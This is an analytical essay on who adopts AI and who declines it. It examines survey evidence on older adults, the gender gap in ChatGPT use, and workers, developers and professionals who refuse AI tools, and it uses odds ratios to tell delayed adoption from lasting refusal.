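Cohort replacement can't explain the 14-point rise among people over 60. About 3% of the group in November had turned 60 since April, and nearly 2% of the April group had died. Even if every newcomer used AI and nobody who died had used it, replacement would have raised the share by less than three points, and a realistic estimate is about one point.

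Ageing can't have made much difference either. If age explained the whole 43-point gap between Pew's youngest and oldest groups, each year of age would lower use by about 0.9 points, or half a point over seven months. So nearly all of the rise came from people who were already 60 or about to turn 60, and who started using AI in 2025.

The size of the rise is less certain. NORC surveyed between 1,090 and 1,245 adults each time, so the older group probably numbered 300 to 400. That gives the rise a margin of error of about eight points, so it may have been as small as six points. The dip among people aged 30 to 44 between August and November is well within the margin of error.

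Between April and November, the gap between people over 60 and people aged 30 to 44 shrank from 25 points to 15, but the gap between people over 60 and people under 30 grew from 18 to 23. NORC describes the age gap as narrowing, which fits the first comparison but not the second.

Generational replacement alone would raise use much more slowly. If each generation kept the share of chatbot users it had in February 2026, use among people 65 and over would go from 23% to about 35% by 2041, a rise of about 12 points. NORC's older group gained slightly more than that in seven months, although NORC asked about AI of any kind, not just chatbots.

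### Different questions, different levels

NORC's 50% and Pew's 23% come from surveys only three months apart, but NORC's figure covers people 60 and older, while Pew's covers people 65 and older. Pew also asked only about chatbots, whereas NORC's wording could include the AI summaries in search results. Verasight's *AI Adoption in 2026* (2026) reports a December 2025 poll in which 64% of American adults, including a majority of every generation, had used AI tools in the past month. In the same poll, 60% had asked a chatbot for help in the past month, compared with the 49% in Pew's survey who ever use one.

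A forecaster should therefore track changes within one series and avoid joining figures from different pollsters. Even within one series, the question can change. Until 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. The later figures are for people who say they use one, so someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up may have moved from user to non-user.

Pew found that use had risen in every age group since the summer of 2024. People in their thirties and forties had caught up with people under 30. Cohort replacement is far too slow to explain that change.

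### Are older adults heading for the same ceiling?

The new users show that many older adults were postponing, but not how many of the remaining non-users will start. Lack of awareness explains part of the remaining gap. In Pew's survey, 30% of people 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots, against 5% of people under 30. If nobody who had heard nothing about chatbots used one, these people made up about two-fifths of the older non-users. On the same assumption, about 33% of the older group and 69% of the youngest used chatbots among those who had heard of them, which narrows the gap from 43 points to 36.

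Dislike of AI doesn't explain the rest of the age gap in chatbot use, because adults under 30 use chatbots most and are also the most pessimistic about AI. Among them, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of people 65 and over, who were more likely to say they weren't sure. Dislike is linked to non-use among individuals. In NORC's November survey, 65% of people who never used AI in their personal lives expected it to make society worse, against 31% of daily users. Most non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, but that is weak evidence about later years.

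If older adults are on the same S-curve as younger ones, their delay is probably short. The odds of chatbot use are 5.2 times as high for people aged 30 to 49 as for people 65 and over, about half the ratio for the internet in 2000. In NORC's data, the odds of chatbot use among people over 60 rose from 0.56 to 1.0 in seven months. That is a speed b of about 1 a year, compared with about 0.14 for internet use among older Americans between 2000 and 2015. At a speed of 1, a ratio of 5.2 means a delay of less than two years. If the true rise was only six percentage points, the delay is about four years. Both estimates combine the age gap from one pollster with the speed from another, and assume that nearly everyone in each age group will end up using chatbots.

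The odds ratio can also help test that assumption, because it should stay near 5 as both groups grow if older adults are only late. When 80% of people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots, about 43% of people 65 and over should too. If the older figure is 35%, the ratio will have risen to 7.4, a sign that older adults are slowing down or levelling off at a lower ceiling. The test stops working if the younger group levels off first, because the ratio then falls as older people catch up.

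NORC's three surveys show no clear change so far. The ratio of use among people aged 45 to 59 to use among people over 60 was 1.8 in April, 1.8 in August and 1.9 in November. A pollster trying to detect an effect of old age itself would need a sample large enough to report people over 80 separately, because internet use in England drops most sharply in that group.

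## Women and ChatGPT: a gap that narrowed

Early use of AI differed by gender as well as age. In 2023 and 2024, surveys in most countries found that men used generative AI more than women did, and researchers warned that the gap could reinforce itself if companies kept training their models mostly on what men typed. By mid-2025, about half of ChatGPT's users had women's names.

### What the early surveys found

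Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, pooled 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found the gender gap in use in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, reports that women's odds of using generative AI were 22% lower than men's across 12 studies. At those odds, if half of men used it, about 44% of women would.

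In a test in Kenya, the researchers also offered more than 17,000 adults help with getting ChatGPT. Women were still 13.1% less likely than men to take it up. Lack of access therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, although someone who turns down one offer may accept a later one.

The best evidence on workers came from Denmark. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations where a chatbot could do much of the work, and linked their answers to government records. About 18,000 of the 100,000 workers they contacted gave complete answers. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap remained among coworkers in the same workplace with similar tasks, so differences in the jobs men and women hold don't explain it. An earlier draft, *The Adoption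 of ChatGPT* (2024), reported a 20-point gap in having used ChatGPT at all.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Among these workers, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used generative AI at work. Controlling for education and seniority widened the gap slightly, because women's qualifications made them more likely to use it. Controlling for industry, occupation and workplace size as well brought the gap to 4.0 points, almost the same as the raw gap.

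### Explanations that implied different forecasts

Some of the proposed causes of the gap would fade with time. According to Jackson, women knew less about AI tools, partly because fewer of them worked in jobs that used such technology, and they were less confident about writing prompts. In Denmark, women who didn't use ChatGPT were more likely than men to say they needed training or weren't sure it was useful, while men more often cited their employer's restrictions. But information alone did not seem to be enough. When Humlum and Vestergaard told workers what experts thought of ChatGPT's usefulness, the workers changed their beliefs but hardly changed their use.

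Other explanations suggested the gap might last. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found, in British surveys from 2023 and 2024, that worries about AI's effects on mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs were associated with less frequent use among women, and that the link was weaker among men. The surveys can't show whether worry kept women from using the tools or whether using the tools made people worry less.

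Women were also more likely to regard using AI as cheating, but this objection partly depends on the rules. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* cites Norwegian research that asked students what they would do under imagined school rules. Female students said they would use chatbots substantially more if their school permitted them, though they may not act on these intentions. Still, a woman who avoids chatbots because she thinks her teacher would call it cheating is closer to the barred pupil of the opening section than to the novelist who refuses.

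Humlum told PsyPost that the Danish figures described ChatGPT's first year and that the inequalities "could narrow or widen over time".

### What first names can show

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and fellow economists at OpenAI and Harvard used ChatGPT's own records and sorted users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. They used several lists of names, including the US Social Security Administration's baby names, according to Harvard Gazette (2025). In the first months after the launch, about 80% of weekly users had masculine names. The share with feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

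These shares imply that if the number of users with masculine names grew fivefold between January 2024 and July 2025, the number with feminine names grew about ninefold. ChatGPT's total number of users grew so much in those eighteen months that the change in shares must have come from women joining rather than men leaving.

Errors in sorting names by gender are unlikely to have produced the 15-point rise in women's share of users, though the exact share is uncertain. Quartz reports that the economists left out names that were ambiguous or missing from their lists. If a quarter of users had such names, and 60% of those users were men, women would have made up 49% of all users in July 2025 instead of 52%.

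A 52% share of users is compatible with any level of use among women, and it can hide opposite gaps in different countries. OpenAI's figures cover only consumer ChatGPT accounts, so they leave out other chatbots and people who use ChatGPT through an employer's contract. They also count someone who sends one message a week the same as someone who uses it all day. In February 2026, 44% of both American men and American women used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). But more men than women used Gemini (29% to 20%), Copilot (22% to 13%) and Claude (9% to 4%).

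### A late start or a lower ceiling

If women follow the same S-curve as men but start later, the odds ratio (women's odds of use divided by men's) stays constant, as with older adults. If that ratio is one half and the speed b is 1 a year, women are ln 2 years behind, or about eight months. In the alternative account, women start at the same time as men and adopt at the same speed, but only 60% of them ever use the tool, while every man eventually does.

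| | When 20% of men use it | When 50% do | When 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late start:** women using it | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| Gap in points | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Odds ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Women's delay | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| **Lower ceiling:** women using it | 12% | 30% | 54% |
| Gap in points | 8 | 20 | 36 |
| Odds ratio | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Women's delay | 7 months | 10 months | 24 months |

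The percentage-point gap is a poor way to tell deferral from rejection during the first half of the adoption curve, because it roughly doubles in both cases. If women are only adopting later than men, the gap keeps growing until about 59% of men use the tool. The odds ratio and the delay stay constant in that case, but worsen if a smaller share of women will ever adopt.

So a forecaster should track the odds ratio or the delay. The odds ratio is unreliable, as it was for age groups, if men's adoption levels off well short of 100%. Measuring the delay requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it does require a record of when men passed the level that women have reached now.

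ChatGPT fits neither account. In the table, women would make up 36% of users at the start under a late start and 38% under a lower ceiling, so OpenAI's 37% for January 2024 could have come from either. Women's share would then stay at 38% under the lower ceiling, while under the late start it would reach 48% only when 90% of men were users. Instead, it reached 52% when about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT. Women were adopting it faster than men had, and their delay disappeared. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told Axios in *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) that the key was getting beyond early adopters. On that view, the 2023 gap reflected who hears about new software first and was a poor measure of how many women would eventually want it.

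### Gaps that remained in 2025 and 2026

Surveys and OpenAI's records both show the gap narrowing, but they differ on how far it has narrowed. The odds ratios below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Survey | Men | Women | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, chatbots, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 0.61 |
| Pew, chatbots, February 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 0.89 |
| Pew, chatbots daily, February 2026 | 27% | 20% | 7 | 0.68 |
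| NORC, AI in personal life, April 2025 | 55% | 43% | 12 | 0.62 |
| NORC, AI in personal life, November 2025 | 67% | 58% | 9 | 0.68 |
| NORC, AI at work, April 2025 | 48% | 34% | 14 | 0.56 |
| NORC, AI at work, November 2025 | 61% | 49% | 12 | 0.61 |
| Henseke, generative AI at work, Europe, 2024 | 13.8% | 9.7% | 4 | 0.67 |

Pew's figures show the gap in overall use almost closing, but part of the change may come from the new survey wording. If more men than women had tried a chatbot once and given up, the new wording alone would have narrowed the gap.

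As NORC reports, the gap narrowed in percentage points between April and November 2025, but the odds ratios rose by only about a tenth, well within the margin of error for surveys of about 1,100 people. The gap looks less discouraging as a time lag, since women's use in November matched men's use five or six months earlier, both at home and at work, give or take at least three months.

Henseke's gap of 4 points in Europe seems much smaller than NORC's 12 points at American workplaces, but the odds ratios are close. Henseke found the gap concentrated in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, where men were 7.5 points ahead of women in the same occupations. Nearly a quarter of workers in those jobs used AI, so the odds ratio was also roughly 0.67. In the least exposed jobs, only 1.5% of workers used AI, and the same ratio would produce a gap of about half a point. Women in highly exposed jobs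 may therefore have been no more reluctant to use AI than women elsewhere.

Two widely reported 22% figures for the gender gap in generative AI use measure different things. The 2024 synthesis found that women's odds of using generative AI were 22% lower than men's. Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, describes a follow-up in which Cranney, Delecourt and Koning combined 76 sources covering about 319,000 respondents. In the follow-up, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, so men's rate was 22% higher than women's. Women's odds were 29% lower, but that doesn't mean the gap grew, since the two syntheses pooled different studies.

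The follow-up also found that the gap narrowed, then stalled at around 16% from early 2025. The lower ceiling for women would keep the ratio between men's and women's rates fixed as use grows, but a late start would look almost the same over so short a period. If men's use rose from 45% to 55% and the odds ratio held steady, a 16% gap would shrink only to 13%, a change that could easily be missed when comparing studies of different countries and groups.

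The lasting difference between men and women may be in how much they use AI. Ethier reports that women spent less time than men on the ten most-visited AI tools, and that the difference was growing for the most advanced products. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) combined a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with records of desktop browsing. In the survey, women were more likely to say they had never used AI. The browsing records showed no statistically significant difference in whether people had ever used it, so some women may use AI without counting it as AI use. Among users, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9%. Some of this difference could be due to delay, because women started later on average and have had less time to form a habit. Comparing men and women who started in the same month would test that.

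The size and even the direction of the gap vary between countries. A German study found that a usage gap of 8% remained after allowing for age, education, income, work, skills and attitudes, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In Ukraine, women led by 69% to 59% in July 2026, according to 24 Канал in *Чоловіки чи жінки* (2026).

Women's and men's attitudes to AI have not converged as their use has. In Pew's survey, 33% of women and 27% of men expected AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years. Between August and November 2025, the share of women who told NORC that AI would make society worse rose from 51% to 59%, while women's use held steady or rose. Women's greater distrust evidently did not stop them from catching up with men in using ChatGPT, but it may still affect how heavily they use AI or what they use it for.

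### The lower half of the curve

The test can't yet distinguish between the two accounts in the first table for use at work, because they predict nearly the same use among women at current levels of adoption. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, as did between 26% and 36% of workers in six European countries. Detecting the fall in the odds ratio from 0.55 to 0.43 with 80% probability would take two surveys, one when 20% of men used the tool and one when 50% did. Each would need about 3,300 men and 3,300 women, more than Pew's whole sample of 5,119.

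The test also works only while use keeps growing. In Germany, France and Italy, the share of workers using AI rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points between mid-2025 and early 2026. Repeating the survey there would show much the same gap whichever explanation was right. If use in those countries has levelled off for good, the gap could last even if women were only slower to start.

AI use is higher in NORC's figures for American workplaces, so they allow an earlier check. If women are simply adopting later, and the odds ratio between their use and men's stays constant, about 71% of women should use AI at work when 80% of men do. If women's use has a lower ceiling, in proportion to the November gap, the figure should be about 64%. But NORC's November sample was small, and the true odds ratio could have been anywhere from 0.48 to 0.78, so later adoption alone predicts between 66% and 76%.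 Telling the two explanations apart with confidence will require a much larger survey now, before men's use reaches 80%.

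## Employees and professionals who decline AI at work

Surveys of AI use at work usually group people whose employer offers no AI tool with people who have one but don't use it. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees and looked at the second group separately. Half of all employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Gallup also found that 28% used it at least a few times a week and 41% said their organisation had adopted AI.

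Gallup's panel surveys the same workers repeatedly, so researchers can follow non-users over time. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed the answers of more than 30,000 panel members aged 20 to 65. "Frequent" use here means at least a few times a week, and "occasional" use means between a few times a month and a few times a year.

| Date | Frequent | Occasional | Once a year, less or never |
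|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 80.6% |
| 2024 | 12.1% | 16.0% | 71.9% |
| Mid-2025 | 19.0% | about 20% | about 61% |
| Early 2026 | 27.4% | about 21% | about 52% |

Makridis concludes that the flow of new users had largely levelled off by mid-2025 and that later growth came from occasional users becoming frequent ones. But the three shares add up to 100%, so if frequent use rose by 8 points after mid-2025 while occasional use stayed near 20%, the share of people who hardly used AI must have fallen by about 9 points. People who had hardly used AI replaced the occasional users who became frequent users.

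Of the workers who said they did not use AI in one survey, 24.6% said they did in the next, while 17.5% of occasional users and 7.1% of frequent users had stopped. Gallup asked about AI once a year until mid-2025 and every three months after that, so these are not yearly rates. As with firms, they also overstate real change, because someone who uses a chatbot once or twice a year may answer differently from one survey to the next.

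### Reasons for leaving the tool alone

Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports why some employees decline the AI tools their organisations make available. Respondents could give more than one reason. The last column is an assessment of what might change each person's mind.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the present way | 46% | 36% | A tool built into the present way of working |
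| Worry about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | Rules, contracts, or a model that runs on the firm's own computers |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% | Perhaps laws or licensing, or nothing |
| Doubt that AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | A better model, or a demonstration |

Non-users were about 1.7 times as likely as infrequent users to mention either ethical opposition to AI or doubts about its usefulness, while the two groups mentioned privacy worries at similar rates. A quarter of infrequent users said they were ethically opposed to AI, so an objection in principle doesn't reliably keep people from using it.

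A lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2026) declines to use AI because of its quality. When she tried it for legal research, it invented information, even in products made for lawyers. She might return to a tool that cited cases reliably. A better model would not persuade a colleague who thinks it wrong to train AI on writers' work without permission, though a licensing deal might. For someone who believes that people should do their own thinking, a better model could even strengthen the objection.

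Kemp's figures only loosely limit how many non-users a better model could win over. The 39% who doubt that AI is useful might all be ethically opposed as well, or none of them might be. So anywhere from 0 to 39% could doubt AI's usefulness without objecting on ethical grounds, and anywhere from 4% to 43% could object on ethical grounds without doubting its usefulness. Gallup could narrow these ranges by publishing how the answers overlap. It could also ask non-users whether they would use a tool that made no mistakes.

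Even so, refusal on principle by people with access seems fairly rare in the workforce as a whole. In every type of job Kemp lists, at least 46% of employees with access used AI frequently. If only the 41% of employees whose organisations have adopted AI have access, then at most 22% of all employees have access and use it infrequently or not at all. Non-users are a subset of that 22%, and 43% of them are ethically opposed, so ethically opposed non-users with access make up less than 10% of all employees. That share could grow as more employers provide AI tools.

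### Developers with no plans to use AI

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys software developers every year. Until 2025, its question about AI use let people who said no choose between "I plan to soon" and "I don't plan to", a distinction most surveys of AI use don't make. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), the 2025 figure from its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the 2026 figure from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

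| Year | Use AI tools | All non-users | Non-users with no plans to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 56% | 30% |
| 2024 | 62% | 38% | 24% |
| 2025 | 79% | 21% | 21% at most |
| 2026 | 83% | 17% | 17% at most |

These estimates assume that the same kinds of developers answered each year. Use rose by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but only 14% of developers had said in 2024 that they planned to start soon. At least 3 points must therefore have come from the 24% with no plans, which is about one in eight of them. The minimum over three years is much higher. Even if all the non-users of 2026, 17% of developers, were among the 30% with no plans in 2023, the other 13 points, or over two-fifths of that group, must have started.

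The survey did not follow the same developers from year to year, however, and anyone can take part. For the whole fall to be an illusion, those with no plans in 2023 would have to have become about half as likely as everyone else to answer. That would be a big change but is possible, since the number of responses fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 30,903 in 2026. Some opponents of AI may have left Stack Overflow because it sells its archive to AI developers, which would exaggerate the fall. Losses among AI users would make it look smaller, and Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people visit the site less for simple questions now that AI can answer them.

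The last row is the weakest because Stack Overflow reworded the question in 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. Respondents ticked the kinds of AI tools they used at work or "I don't use AI tools", so the survey no longer separates the two kinds of non-user. This doesn't affect the comparison of 2024 with 2025.

A smaller survey in April 2026 asked about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) shows that the share of developers who planned to use agents but hadn't started fell from 17% in 2025 to 4%. Most of that fall probably came from people starting as planned, because agent use almost doubled. But the share of all developers who used no AI-assisted technology rose from 14% to 21%. That would suggest hardening refusal if the two samples were alike, but they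 were different, and the April sample was much smaller. In the full survey later in the year, 17% of developers used no AI tools.

Developers who use AI also decline it for particular tasks. In the 2026 survey, 46% said they didn't use AI for communication and didn't plan to, although most of them presumably used it for code. Only 35% rated it useful for communication, compared with about 75% for writing software. A forecast of how many people will use AI at work is therefore a poor guide to how much of their work they will use it for.

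### Doctors and illustrators

In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of physicians using AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Cautious doctors had a way to start, because they could use AI for visit notes and still make the diagnosis themselves. A forecaster in 2023 could easily have missed this and attributed the 62% who weren't using AI to professional caution.

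Illustrators and writers have organised against AI. In December 2022, artists filled the portfolio site ArtStation with images protesting against AI-generated art. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that barred film and television companies from requiring writers to use AI. Some academics have signed open letters refusing to use generative AI in their teaching.

Protests show that some members of a profession feel strongly, but not how many others agree. In Makridis's data for early 2026, roughly 28% to 35% of people in arts and media jobs used AI frequently and another 26% to 31% used it occasionally. Together they made up more than half, a higher share than among workers in general. Fortune (2026) reported that a majority of people who work at colleges and universities used AI at least a few times a year.

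These figures probably understate refusal among the protesters, because arts and media jobs include public relations and design, and a survey of employees leaves out many freelance illustrators and novelists. But a boycott may lead some members to hide their AI use, which would make refusal look more common than it is.

Organised refusal is harder to forecast than private refusal because the members' decisions depend on each other. An illustrator who breaks a public pledge risks losing friends and commissions, whereas a novelist who refused privately can change her mind on her own. Organised refusals therefore last longer, but they are also more likely to end all at once, for instance if a union reached a deal on payment for training data. Such a deal would be what Manski calls an aggregate shock.

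### Is it the person or the workplace?

The nature of the work can't fully explain who uses AI, because people who do the same work differ in whether they use it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 14,000 American workers on which of their occupation's ten main tasks they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. Among workers who did a given task, the share using AI for it was below 70% for every task and below half for most.

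The workplace seems to affect how often employees use AI. Kemp reports that, among employees with access to AI, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. Among workers of similar age, sex, education and other characteristics, Makridis found that those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. But people who use AI every day are more likely to have noticed their employer's strategy and to regard their manager as supportive. Graduates were about 10 percentage points more likely to report a clear strategy, which suggests that the answer depends partly on the respondent.

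People who change employers offer a way to separate the two influences. Suppose that a person's chance of using AI is the sum of three parts, one for the person (P), one for the workplace (W) and one for the date (T). When people move, P stays the same:

change for people who move = (W_new − W_old) + change in T

change for people who stay = change in T

The effect of the workplace is the rise in AI use among people who change employers minus the rise among similar people who stay. Suppose 30% of staff use AI at the old employers and 70% at the new ones. If use rises by 35 points among the movers and by 10 points among the stayers, the workplace accounts for 25 points of the 40-point gap. The other 15 points come from differences between the people the two sets of employers hire.

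Someone who starts using AI soon after moving to a firm where most colleagues use it was probably held back by the old workplace, and counts as a postponer even if they had told a pollster they had no plans to start. Someone who still doesn't use it after the move is more likely to be a refuser. This method can mislead if people change employers because they want to use AI, or if the new job involves different tasks. Comparing only people who stay in the same occupation would help with the second problem.

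Makridis has Gallup panel data that could be used to study whether people start using AI after changing employers, but he studied burnout, job satisfaction and engagement instead. Gallup does not record who its panel members work for, so he inferred a move whenever a person's stated time with their employer dropped by more than a year between surveys. He then compared up to two surveys from before the move with up to two from after it. Among the movers, frequent AI users whose workplaces had no clear AI strategy reported burnout 0.27 standard deviations higher than people who hardly used AI. A clear strategy offset most of the difference.

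Bick and colleagues found that changes in AI use at work that had little to do with workers' own preferences predicted whether those workers used AI outside work. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, and that people who have learned it for one purpose go on to find others. If so, a workplace can turn non-users into users who keep using AI after they leave.

### Managers as gatekeepers

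A manager can hold back a whole team's adoption of AI. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, one summarised evidence that it replaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how much they intended to adopt AI in their teams and argue for it.

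The video about job losses lowered these intentions by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the average of the neutral group. The productivity video had no detectable effect on average, probably because most managers already had a good opinion of AI, but it did raise support among managers whose teams used AI little. The experiment measured intentions minutes after the videos, so it can't show whether any team ended up using AI less. If the effect lasts, some employees who seem reluctant to use AI may be getting less support from managers who have read about layoffs.

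Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI don't necessarily avoid it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that people who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Makridis also found that workers who feared replacement used AI more often. Using AI may cause the fear, so fear could still keep some people from starting. But a survey showing that a profession is worried doesn't establish that its members will refuse to use AI.

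### What people do when the tool is one click away

In *Opting Out of Generative AI*, Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski (2025) report an experiment in Germany that took place outside the workplace. In September 2023, they randomly divided 1,636 members of an online survey panel into three groups. The first group had to write down their opinion of a law on renewable energy, the second had to look the law up on the web, and the third had to ask about it using Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. The link to Perplexity required no account. People who abandoned the task were not paid.

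In the chatbot group, 51% avoided the task, compared with 31% in the search group and 17% in the writing group. Tasks were assigned at random, so the chatbot itself must account for most of the 20-point gap between the chatbot and search groups. Avoidance was highest, at about 74%, among people with the least education. Only 30% of those who avoided the chatbot had used one before, compared with 58% of those who completed the task.

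The researchers interpret the gap as reluctance to use chatbots, since the task took fewer steps than a web search. But the people who avoided it also expected chatbots to be harder to use and were no more anxious about AI than the others, which fits unfamiliarity at least as well as rejection. A single refusal in 2023 of a tool that ran on the original ChatGPT's model is also weak evidence about what the same people do now. The experiment's design is more useful than its result, because repeating it every year with the same panel would show who keeps declining when cost, access and employers are not obstacles.

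### When use is compulsory

Employers can also raise AI use. Hartley and colleagues note that companies increasingly consider employees' use of AI in annual performance reviews. Someone who refused AI but now has to use it counts as a user in surveys and usage logs, even if their opinion of it has not changed.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) suggests that some developers use AI tools despite disliking them. It found that 21.5% of developers had an unfavourable view of using AI at work, but only 17% used no AI tools. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of those who disliked AI were using it. In 2025, 20% had an unfavourable view and 21% used no AI tools, so everyone who disliked AI could have been a non-user. Pressure from employers is one possible reason for the change, but people can also dislike a tool and find it worth using.

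Researchers can ask people directly how mandatory AI use feels at work. DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, does this in its *Survey Questions*, using a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Usage logs could help check the answers. If a firm requires staff to use its assistant once a week and a large group uses it exactly once a week, much of that group is probably complying with the rule without having accepted the tool.

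The clearest evidence comes when an employer drops a rule requiring AI use, or when someone moves to an employer without one. Suppose that 55 of a firm's 100 employees use AI before it becomes compulsory, all 100 use it under the rule, and 80, including the original 55, still use it a year after the rule ends. Of the 45 earlier non-users, 25 now use AI willingly, either because compulsory use persuaded them or because they would have started anyway. The other 20 stopped once they could. Taking the compulsory figure as a forecast of voluntary use would have overestimated it by 20 points, and counting every earlier non-user as a refuser would have underestimated it by 25.
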